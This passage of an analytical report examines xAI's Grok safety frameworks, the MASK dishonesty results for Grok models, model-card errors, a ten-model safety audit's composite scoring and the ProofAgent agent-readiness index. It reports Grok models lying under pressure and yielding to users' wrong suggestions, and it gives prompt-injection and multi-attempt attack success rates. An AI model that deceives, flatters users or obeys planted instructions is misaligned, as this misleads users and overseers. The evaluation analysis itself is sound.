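On July 9, 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a finished framework or a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but had not published them. The final framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are dated August 20, six weeks after the release and six months after the draft framework.

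Stelling and colleagues cite this release as an example of a company not following through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. That is a little too strong, since the draft covered only future models "not currently in development" and xAI wrote in it only that it "may publish" benchmark results. xAI's promise in Seoul is a better basis for the complaint, because the company committed there to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). The model card eventually provided some of this information, but only after people had been using the model for six weeks.

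By August, ten of the eleven example thresholds were gone. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking skill. It also exceeded the biology thresholds, as the table shows for four of the six capability tests.

| Test | Draft's example threshold | Earlier AI models, as cited in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 35.4% | 60% |
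| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% | 79% |

Grok 4's results aren't directly comparable with the draft's thresholds, because xAI removed the model's safeguards for these tests. The thresholds were for judging whether safeguards were adequate, so they presumably applied to a model with its safeguards on. The third column supports this reading, since it shows that existing models already exceeded all four thresholds. xAI is unlikely to have proposed limits on raw capability that its competitors had already passed. It is unknown how Grok 4 would have scored with its safeguards on. Without the thresholds, xAI also had no published standard for those scores to meet.

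xAI's August 2025 framework had two numeric limits. A model had to lie on fewer than half of the questions in a test called MASK, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The wording on emergencies had also softened. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the final version it "may" do either. Under SaferAI's scoring rule, both changes should cost marks.

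xAI's December 2025 framework, rewritten to comply with a new California law, kept the two limits. xAI's June 2026 framework has no numeric thresholds at all. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The 2026 version adds commitments that SaferAI rewards. xAI commits to doing a full risk assessment at least once a year, estimating the probability and severity of each risk, and investigating serious incidents. The framework could gain marks on some criteria while losing them on thresholds, so its overall score might not fall. But outsiders could check a model against the old limits using one published number, which they can't do with the new standard of "acceptable".

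### The honesty limit and Grok's results

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and records its answer. The tester then asks separately what the model believes and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. Under xAI's limit of "less than 1 out of 2", a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass.

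xAI published these results while the limit was in force:

| Model and mode | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% | Yes |
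| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |

The first failure came six days after xAI published the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model is for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. That argument about risk is reasonable, but xAI had stated the limit as a criterion for deploying a system, and the card never mentions the limit. xAI also acknowledges in the card that people can use the model for general chat, which is why it ran the test.

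The company suspected that its safety training was part of the cause, because that training had taught the model to answer any request that did not show clear criminal intent. The same model had an answer rate of 0.00 on a set of plainly harmful chat requests, so an average of the two results would have looked acceptable.

In the August framework, xAI wrote that it uses the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to tell its models not to deceive. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) repeats this in one passage but states in another that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction of that kind. Adding one cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 percent without. The product therefore apparently lacked a control that xAI had described in its framework, and the non-reasoning mode would have failed even with it.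 xAI advised developers who need truthful answers to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves.

Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it did worse than Grok 4. It also gave in to users' wrong suggestions more often, at a rate of 19 or 23 percent depending on the mode, up from 7 percent. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show that kind of decline until a model fails. Six weeks later, in the December framework, xAI repeated its statement that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings.

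The improvement reported in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is large but hard to interpret. xAI used a modified version of MASK and compared the result with Grok 4's earlier result of 43 percent. It reported no result for the model's multi-agent mode because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, lists a test called MASK-Rectified in the cards for two later models, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, so those results may not be comparable with the earlier ones either.

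*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, passing the test would provide little information about the risk that xAI chose it to control. The limit is still somewhat useful for judging the company, because we can see what xAI did when a result did not meet it.

xAI published fewer results for the other limit, on restricted questions. The closest figures are in the Grok 4.1 card, for the filter that screens incoming requests. The filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests and almost no restricted chemistry requests, which would be within the 5 percent limit. When testers disguised the requests with a prompt injection attack, it missed 20 percent of the biology requests and 12 percent of the chemistry requests. xAI never specified whether the limit applied under attack,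 and the model itself might have refused some requests that got past the filter. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that the filter stops "almost all" direct requests but gave no number.

The text of these cards can be unreliable even when the tables are sound. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack a model by planting instructions in material it reads. The attack success rate was at most 5 percent for Grok 4.1 and 33 percent for Grok 4.20. xAI used the same sentence to comment on its adversarial results in both cards, saying that its safety training can "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system".

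The tables have also been wrong. In the Grok 4 card, xAI reported an answer rate of zero on harmful requests in six languages. In November it disclosed that an error had limited the earlier tests to English. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the requests. xAI deserves credit for correcting this publicly, but for three months anyone relying on the cards would have believed that the model also refused harmful requests in Chinese and Arabic.

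### Incidents that the framework did not cover

Grok's best-known failures had little to do with either limit. In July 2025 the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme. xAI also said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, it searched for what the company or its founder, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI changed the system prompt and published the changes.

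Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, ran its own tests and warned customers on its *Grok 4* product page that the model was less aligned than the others it had tested and sold the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests of the app, the website and the X account, citing poor age verification and failing content moderation. The sexualized images that apparently led to xAI's F for Current Harms in the AI Safety Index are a similar failure.

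These incidents don't breach the August framework or prove it false, since xAI concentrated there on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But they show how little a framework score covers. A company could get full marks from SaferAI for managing catastrophic risks and still sell a chatbot that is unsafe for teenagers.

### What one company can show about documents

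xAI isn't an example of good paperwork concealing bad conduct. Its score is below the median and its record is poor, which is what one would expect if frameworks did predict behavior. Anyone who took the 16 percent as a warning was right to.

The case is stronger evidence about single commitments. xAI's honesty limit was precise, public and easy to check, yet the company released two models with results above it within a month. Raters therefore can't treat a written limit as proof that released models meet it. We can't tell from one case how often companies break such limits, or whether those with better frameworks break fewer.

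Five companies appear in both SaferAI's table and the AI Safety Index, which allows a rough comparison. SaferAI ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The Future of Life Institute's grades for Current Harms put them in almost the same order, except that Google DeepMind is level with OpenAI and well ahead of Meta. This is mildly encouraging for using safety documents to predict behavior, but five companies is a very small sample, and a company's general reputation may influence both sets of raters. Companies with large safety teams may also be better at both writing policies and training models, without one causing the other.

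A proper study would check each company's dated promises against what it later did, then compare the results for strong and weak frameworks. Simply counting broken promises could mislead, because a company that makes few promises can break only a few. Four of SaferAI's top five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, but that may only be because they had made substantial pledges in the first place.

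Companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and 12 did so while at least six did not. This promise is the easiest to check but also the least informative, because it only required companies to produce a document.

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to avoid making precise ones. It is unknown whether this influenced xAI's decision to drop its numbers in June 2026.

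### Two earlier scores

People were scoring AI companies on their documents before most safety frameworks existed. In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published 42 best practices, and six companies published their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies against these practices in a rapid review on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They gave a policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed to meet. Anthropic got 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

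The middle mark makes this scale generous. A policy that "maybe" met all 42 practices would get 50 percent, more than Meta got. Microsoft reached 75 percent even though its section on managing increasingly capable models only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected the government had worded this practice too vaguely.

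The 2023 assessment that gave Anthropic 82 percent compared its policy with a list of current good practice. SaferAI, which gave it 34 percent, used the standard it would expect of a nuclear plant or an airline, so the lower score does not mean that Anthropic's policies got worse.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in the same year, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected that the Index gave too much weight to things companies can easily fix on paper without changing anything. It predicted that companies would hire people to write a document for each item. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 percent, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. By EleutherAI's count, releasing a model's weights and training data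 earned 3 of the 100 points. The critics had an interest in the result, since they had worked on the open model BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought it should have scored 85 percent.

The Index replied that it did reward open weights, and listed six indicators on which developers that release their weights earn points. EleutherAI checked and found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. On questions about user data, the Index offered to give points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. A research project that never collected user data could then earn the points by adding a sentence, which is largely what EleutherAI had objected to.

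The Index now covers xAI. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes xAI's privacy policy on what the company does with users' ratings of Grok's answers. It concludes that the policy gives some information about using such data for training but does not directly address the indicator. This reading is stricter than a keyword search, but it still measures how well a document answers a question.

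EleutherAI's objection is sound about safety, but disclosure is valuable in its own right. Outsiders know that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's honesty limit only because xAI published the figure. A company that ran the same test and withheld the result would have the same framework score and a better public record.

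## A ten-model audit: how disclosure items widen a safety gap

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey by Ulurmak and Kurban, includes an audit of ten AI models. The audit gives every item score and separate averages for behavior and disclosure, so readers can measure how much disclosure items affect a safety score.

Every item runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four items measure behavior. Resistance to one attack attempt is 1 minus the attack success rate, so a model that is attacked successfully 5 percent of the time scores 0.95. Resistance to 100 attempts is 1 minus the success rate when an attacker gets 100 tries. The sycophancy score is higher for models that avoid telling users what they want to hear, and the privacy score is higher for models that protect private information.

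The other two items rely on documentary evidence. Transparency measures how much the developer discloses, and auditability measures whether outsiders can check it. Ulurmak and Kurban rated both as 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00 on their own three-level scale, inspired by the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The composite safety score is the plain mean of the six items:

Composite = (one attempt + 100 attempts + sycophancy + privacy + transparency + auditability) / 6

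The behavior means and composites in the table below are calculated from the item scores. Closed models, unlike open-weight ones, are available only through the developer's service. An (e) marks a value that Ulurmak and Kurban list as estimated in a separate table on evidence availability.

| Model | Access | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | Sycophancy | Privacy | Behavior mean | Transparency | Auditability | Composite |
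|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.745 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.3 | Closed | 0.95 | 0.40 (e) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.723 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.705 |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 0.94 | 0.35 (e) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.695 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.687 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.80 (e) | 0.22 (e) | 0.72 (e) | 0.45 (e) | 0.548 | 0.33 (e) | 0.33 (e) | 0.475 |
| Llama 4 | Open | 0.84 | 0.52 (e) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.665 | 0.67 | 0.33 (e) | 0.610 |
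| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.86 | 0.48 (e) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.655 | 0.33 (e) | 0.33 (e) | 0.547 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 0.90 | 0.20 (e) | 0.75 | 0.50 (e) | 0.588 | 0.33 | 0.33 (e) | 0.502 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Open | 0.74 (e) | 0.22 (e) | 0.68 | 0.40 (e) | 0.510 | 0.33 (e) | 0.33 (e) | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.72 (e) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.42 (e) | 0.498 | 0.33 | 0.33 (e) | 0.442 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 0.70 | 0.18 (e) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.478 | 0.33 (e) | 0.33 (e) | 0.428 |

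### A third of the weight, half of the gap

The closed models average 0.66 on the composite and the open-weight models 0.50, a gap of 0.16. On the four behavioral items alone, the gap is 0.11. On the two disclosure items, it is 0.27. Behavior has four sixths of the weight and disclosure two sixths, so the composite gap breaks down like this:

(4/6 × 0.112) + (2/6 × 0.268) = 0.075 + 0.089 = 0.164

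Disclosure has 33 percent of the weight but accounts for 54 percent of the gap. The next table shows the calculation for each item. Every item has an assigned weight of 16.7 percent.

| Item | Closed mean | Open mean | Gap | Share of composite gap | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.117 | 12% | 11% |
| 100 attempts | 0.335 | 0.292 | 0.043 | 4% | 12% |
| Sycophancy | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.092 | 9% | 9% |
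| Privacy | 0.650 | 0.453 | 0.197 | 20% | 18% |
| Transparency | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.198 | 20% | 21% |
| Auditability | 0.668 | 0.330 | 0.338 | 34% | 28% |

The share of the gap depends on how one groups the models. The last column doesn't, because it covers the differences among all ten. It uses the standard formula for effective weight, which *Ratings and rankings* traces to work on psychological testing by Stanley and Wang in 1968:

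Effective weight of item i = covariance(wᵢxᵢ, S) / variance(S)

Here S is the composite, xᵢ is the item's score and wᵢ its assigned weight. The covariance is large when an item's scores vary a lot and tend to be high for the same models that score high overall. Effective weights always add to 100 percent, but an item's effective weight can be negative if the best models overall do worst on it. In the audit, the two disclosure items have a combined effective weight of 49 percent.

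One reason is that disclosure scores vary more than behavioral scores. The standard deviation is 0.17 for transparency and 0.22 for auditability, but only 0.07 to 0.13 for the behavioral items. Disclosure scores vary more because they use a three-level scale, on which two developers either tie or differ by at least a third of the scale. Moving up one level on one disclosure item adds about 0.057 to the composite. Going from the audit's worst score for resistance to 100 attempts (0.15) to its best (0.52) adds only slightly more, 0.062.

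It is also hard to know how much difference one level represents. Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge that putting ordered ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make the steps equal in size. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which audits three AI developers' disclosures, acknowledges a similar weakness in a separate scoring step. The 1-to-5 rubric for that step defines only the two ends, so the scores in between depend on the authors' judgment.

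The other reason is that some items are correlated with each other. *Ratings and rankings* illustrates this with a university dean who rescales scores for publications, teaching and administration to have the same spread, then weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching. In the AI audit, the three models with the best behavior also have high marks on both disclosure items, and these items reinforce each other. Transparency has a correlation of 0.91 with the composite, compared with 0.67 for resistance to 100 attempts.

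Rescaling would therefore only partly solve the problem. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) notes that items with equal weights and equal spreads still have unequal implicit weights if some correlate more strongly with the rest. A builder who wanted disclosure to account for only a third of this particular gap could instead halve its assigned weight to about 17 percent.

The ten models rank in the same order by behavior alone as by the composite score. The disclosure items do change the distances between models, which can be enough to change a conclusion. Ulurmak and Kurban used a standard test to check whether the difference between closed and open-weight models could be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one, is 0.075 for behavior and 0.031 for the composite. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, only the composite gap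 is statistically significant. A rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.070 for the composite, above that cutoff, and Ulurmak and Kurban treat all of these values as descriptive.

The paper also compares safety with capability, which it scores separately. Capability has a rank correlation of 0.18 with resistance to 100 attempts and 0.53 with the composite. The paper links this difference to the mixing of behavior with disclosure. But the models rank the same with or without the disclosure items, so the behavioral items alone would also give 0.53. The higher correlation comes from the other three behavioral items. With only ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

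### Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3

Google's Gemini 3 and the open-weight Mistral Large 3 have similar behavior scores, at 0.695 and 0.655, but their composite scores differ by 0.14. Gemini is one level higher on each of the two disclosure items, which accounts for 81 percent of that difference.

Mistral also does better on the hardest behavioral item, resistance to 100 attempts, scoring 0.48 to Gemini's 0.35. That may be the most relevant score for someone worried about a persistent attacker. Gemini has small leads on single attempts and sycophancy and a larger one on privacy, so high scores offset low ones within the behavioral items too.

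If Mistral's developer moved up one level on transparency and auditability, the model's composite score would rise from 0.55 to 0.66, the average of the closed models. The developer could do this without changing the model.

### Estimated values beside measured ones

The comparison of Gemini and Mistral has a serious weakness because both of their scores for 100 attempts are estimates. This item is the most demanding behavioral one, and Ulurmak and Kurban had to estimate it more often than any other. They list only two of its ten values as reported, those for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

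This is probably because developers seldom publish such results. According to VentureBeat's comparison of disclosures, Anthropic published attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI and Google published no results by number of attempts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

Nobody can work out the missing value from a single-attempt result either. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's scores match a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the chart that Anthropic published, which puts the attack success rate at 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63.0 percent for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate after k attempts would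 be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, or 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100. The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, presumably because many attacks are similar and fail for the same reasons.

In the same chart, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 92.0 percent of the time over 100 attempts, which would be a resistance of 0.08. The audit's estimate is much higher, at 0.35. Ulurmak and Kurban identify Gemini 3 only as a product, so they may have had another version or test in mind. The chart also comes from a competitor's product launch, although Gray Swan did the testing. With 0.08 in place of 0.35, Gemini's behavior mean would fall to 0.628, below Mistral's 0.655. Better disclosure would hide this in the composite, where Gemini would still score 0.642, well above Mistral's 0.547. The closed models' average for 100 attempts would also drop to 0.27, below the open-weight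 models' 0.29.

That is one substitution, and Mistral's 0.48 may be just as far off. The audit can't show which of the two models better resists a persistent attacker.

Readers who look only at the main table of scores would not know this. It flags 13 of 70 values as estimated, the same number that Ulurmak and Kurban give in the text. Five of those flags are on capability scores, which aren't part of the composite. Of the 60 values that are, the main table flags eight as estimated, but their availability table lists 27, or 45 percent. Neither Gemini's 0.35 nor Mistral's 0.48 is flagged in the main table.

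Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two labels mean different things, because a composite value can combine reported and estimated components. This explains the capability scores, five of which are listed as "mixed" in the availability table. It explains Gemini's 0.35 less well, which has no flag in one table and the plain label "estimated" in the other.

The disclosure items have the same problem, and it matters most in auditability, which supplies a third of the composite gap. Seven of the ten auditability ratings are estimates, including those of all six open-weight models, and all seven are 0.33. These low ratings may well be right, since finding little documentation is evidence of poor disclosure. But the composite treats estimates in the behavioral columns the same way, even though finding no published attack results is not evidence that a model resists attacks badly.

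### Several tests in one column

Even the reported values come from different tests. Ulurmak and Kurban took them from developers' documents and independent benchmarks. The tests differ in the attacks used, how testers judged success and how many tries the attacker had. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that two resistance scores can be incomparable even when both are calculated as 1 minus an attack success rate.

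Claude Opus 4.5's system card shows how much the choice of test can matter. For the test behind the audit's 0.37, Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on several models. Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker, a system that keeps refining its attacks, and gave it 200 attempts, twice as many as in the Gray Swan test. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 10.0 percent of the time on coding tasks and never on tasks that involved operating a computer. Those results would score 0.90 and 1.00. With extended thinking off, the attacker succeeded 28.6 percent of the time on computer-use tasks, which would score 0.71. An auditor could defend using any of these scores for "persistent attacks", and the choice would move the model's composite by up to 0.105, almost two levels on a disclosure item.

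Such comparisons haven't become easier with newer models. In a later comparison covering Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and an internal browser evaluation, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of its own connectors.

The choice of models also limits the audit. Ulurmak and Kurban deliberately picked the ten to include both closed and open-weight models, so the averages don't represent either group in general. Researchers can also examine and attack downloadable weights in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, so any additional known failures in open-weight models may partly reflect more testing.

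Grok 4 is closed but has the lowest disclosure ratings, and the availability table lists all six of its composite items as estimated. Removing it widens the composite gap from 0.16 to 0.23, but disclosure's share of the gap stays at 54 percent. With the lower Gemini figure, that share would be 58 percent. The share changes less than the gap under these two changes, though other corrections could still move it.

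The audit is therefore poor evidence about whether closed models are safer than open-weight ones. It does show that, under this formula, a third of any difference in disclosure passes into the safety score, whether or not the models behave differently. Ulurmak and Kurban themselves decline to emphasize a ranking because the composite combines unlike things. They recommend keeping separate records of how a model behaved, where each value came from and who checked it.

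## The ProofAgent Index: a readiness score with a veto

The ten-model audit takes a plain mean, so better disclosure offsets worse behavior at a constant rate. Fouad Bousetouane designed the ProofAgent Index (2026) to limit this offsetting while still producing a single score. It rates AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) from 0 to 100. Its formula makes a low mark harder to offset and caps the score of any agent with a problem serious enough to block release. In Bousetouane's test, however, a system that failed and a system that passed both scored 80.00.

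Bousetouane works for ProofAI, which develops the index and the open-source software that computes it, and declares this as a conflict of interest.

### The four marks

The index combines four marks, each from 0 to 100.

| Mark | What it grades | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The agent's conduct in adversarial conversations | Behavioral |
| Context | The agent's setup: instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and guardrails | Documentary, although the agent runs on these files |
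| Compliance | Agreement with rules such as the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Documentary or implementation, depending on the rule |
| Governance | Whether the organization can authorize, monitor, audit and control the agent | Mostly documentary |

Bousetouane (2026) argues in *ProofAgent Harness* that tests of single outputs miss failures that emerge over several turns, so the Evaluation mark comes from conversations. According to ProofAgent's description of version 0.3 of the software, one AI model picks adversarial scenarios, called traps, from a library of 64. Another plays the user and increases the pressure each turn, using what the agent has already conceded. Three AI jurors, one rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian, then score the transcript from 0 to 10 on five measures, including safety and resistance to manipulation. The median score counts, and the jurors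 vote again if they differ by more than two points.

The Governance mark is based on much weaker evidence because it relies on a profile in which the developer describes the agent. The software adds records such as the version tested. A sample profile for an agent that assesses creditworthiness lists the agent's level of autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether a human oversees it. These entries matter because an agent that makes decisions about people's credit needs stricter limits than an internal assistant.

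### How a geometric mean treats a low mark

A geometric mean multiplies the marks and takes a root, where an ordinary mean adds them and divides. With four equally weighted marks, the formula is:

Index = (Evaluation × Context × Compliance × Governance)^(1/4)

This formula reproduces all twelve scores that Bousetouane published. The index also has a constant, set to 1 in the test, that apparently acts as a minimum mark. Without a minimum, a single zero would make the whole score zero.

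Taking logarithms shows what has changed:

ln(Index) = ¼ (ln Evaluation + ln Context + ln Compliance + ln Governance)

The index still averages the marks, but it uses their logarithms, so marks now offset each other in proportion instead of point for point. If the Evaluation mark halves, doubling any other mark restores the score. A fall in one mark from 100 to 90 lowers the score by about 2.6 percent, while a fall from 10 to 0 reduces it to zero, unless the index sets a minimum mark above zero.

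The best-known use of this method is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income and switched to a geometric mean in 2010. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, with a geometric mean, a 1 percent decline in any of the three has the same effect on the index, and a high score in one no longer offsets a low score in another point for point. UNDP's *Technical Notes 1–6* still define the index as the cube root of the product of the three scores.

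A geometric mean often penalizes a low mark only slightly. The two invented systems that tied at 75 under an ordinary mean would score 71.4 (System A) and 74.2 under a geometric one. This correctly ranks the poorly behaved System A lower, but its behavior mark of 40 lowers its score by less than four points.

A better test of the formula is how badly an agent can behave and still reach a given score. An agent becomes eligible for release with caveats at a score of 65 and counts as ready at 85. The table shows the lowest Evaluation mark that reaches each threshold, assuming no block.

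| Other three marks | For 65, ordinary mean | For 65, geometric mean | For 85, ordinary mean | For 85, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 0 | 17.9 | 40 | 52.2 |
| 90 each | 0 | 24.5 | 70 | 71.6 |
| 80 each | 20 | 34.9 | 100 | Impossible |

The geometric mean is stricter throughout, and it prevents an agent that scores zero on behavior from counting as ready because of its other scores. But an agent that scores 53 on behavior could still count as ready if all its other scores were perfect.

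The OECD handbook recommends geometric means to builders who want some limit on compensation, but says that neither arithmetic nor geometric means are suitable if a gain in one dimension must never make up for a loss in another. It also notes that a geometric mean gives whoever is being scored more reason to work on their weakest area. If an agent scores 50 for behavior and 90 for everything else, a point of behavior adds 1.8 times as much to the overall score as a point of governance. The developer may still start with governance if it is much easier to improve.

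### The cap, the bands and missing evidence

The veto applies after the four marks are averaged. If the assessment finds a release-blocking problem, the index can't exceed 64, one point below the lower threshold, however high the marks are. This is less drastic than the rule in OpenAI's risk scorecard, where the worst category determines the overall rating.

A score of 85 or more puts an agent in the "Ready" band, a score from 65 up to 85 puts it in "Caveats", and an agent with a block is "Blocked". The software's report gives the score before and after the cap and lists the finding behind any block. The uncapped score lets developers see progress, because a blocked agent can improve a lot while its capped score stays at 64. The report also records which version of the agent and its setup the result applies to, so a reader can check whether that version is the one now in use.

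The treatment of missing evidence affects a geometric mean more than an ordinary one. Leaving out System A's missing behavioral result gives it a score of 87. Scoring that result as zero, which counts as 1 if that is the minimum mark, lowers the geometric mean to 28 but the ordinary mean only to 65. The OECD handbook warns that a value may be missing because of what it is, and that no statistical test can detect this. A developer with a bad test result, for example, has a reason not to publish it.

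If a user doesn't supply the agent's setup files, ProofAgent's software caps the agent's score at 5 out of 10 for following instructions and at 8 for avoiding made-up facts. It is more lenient about governance. In Bousetouane's test, agents without a complete governance profile still scored between 50 and 64 for governance.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes other ways of handling missing evidence, used in scores that rate how well AI agents can use websites and online shops. One score counts an unmeasured stage as zero. Another is published with the share of its core checks that were completed, and a third omits numbers where the evidence is too thin. The paper's own benchmark separates information that was insufficient from information that nobody read, and leaves a shop unranked if coverage falls below a minimum. Both rules would suit safety scores too, because a failed test and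 an absent one call for different responses.

Such gaps are common. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no data from third-party testing. ProofAgent's software avoids part of the problem by running its own tests, but an outsider would still need the setup files and governance records to work out the other three marks.

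### Twelve configurations and an unseen exam

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, one for each combination of two domains (healthcare and finance), three models and two setups. The models were Llama 3 8B (weak), Llama 3.3 70B (mid) and Llama 4 Maverick (strong). The basic setup had vague instructions, poorly described tools and few guardrails. The full setup improved all of these and added governance evidence.

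For each configuration, the software computed the index from 25 turns of conversation, then ran a 10-turn exam with different traps. A configuration failed the exam if it made a release-blocking error or exceeded the failure tolerance for its level of risk. Using new traps was sensible because the index is useful only if it predicts behavior beyond the turns used to compute it.

| Domain | Model | Setup | Evaluation | Context | Compliance | Governance | Index | Blocked | Exam |
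|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Weak | Basic | 2 | 28 | 55 | 50 | 19.81 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare | Weak | Basic | 3 | 30 | 56 | 51 | 22.52 | Yes | Fail |
| Finance | Mid | Basic | 50 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 52.98 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare | Mid | Basic | 51 | 40 | 69 | 62 | 54.35 | Yes | Fail |
| Finance | Strong | Basic | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare | Strong | Basic | 52 | 44 | 71 | 64 | 56.78 | Yes | Fail |
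| Finance | Weak | Full | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | No | Fail |
| Healthcare | Weak | Full | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | No | Fail |
| Finance | Mid | Full | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | No | Pass |
| Healthcare | Mid | Full | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | No | Pass |
| Finance | Strong | Full | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | No | Pass |
| Healthcare | Strong | Full | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | No | Pass |

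### Two systems that score 80

The finance agent with the mid model and the healthcare agent with the weak model and full setup both scored 80.00 and landed in the "Caveats" band, but only the finance agent passed the exam. The healthcare agent got 52.04 for behavior, although it had the best governance mark of all twelve configurations and 92 for both context and compliance. The finance agent got 96 for behavior and lower marks than the healthcare agent for everything else.

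An ordinary mean would have ranked the failing agent above the passing one, at 82.3 to 80.5, whereas the geometric mean ties them. Giving behavior a weight of 0.4 and each other mark 0.2 would have separated them, with geometric means of 73.4 for the failing agent and 83.0 for the passing one.

Bousetouane also ran the same grid for 10,000 turns in 1,000 conversations. These are the shares of turns with a defect, such as an unsafe action, a misused tool or an invented fact. They combine the two domains, whose overall defect rates were almost identical.

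| Model | Basic setup | Full setup |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Mid | 49.79% | 0.54% |
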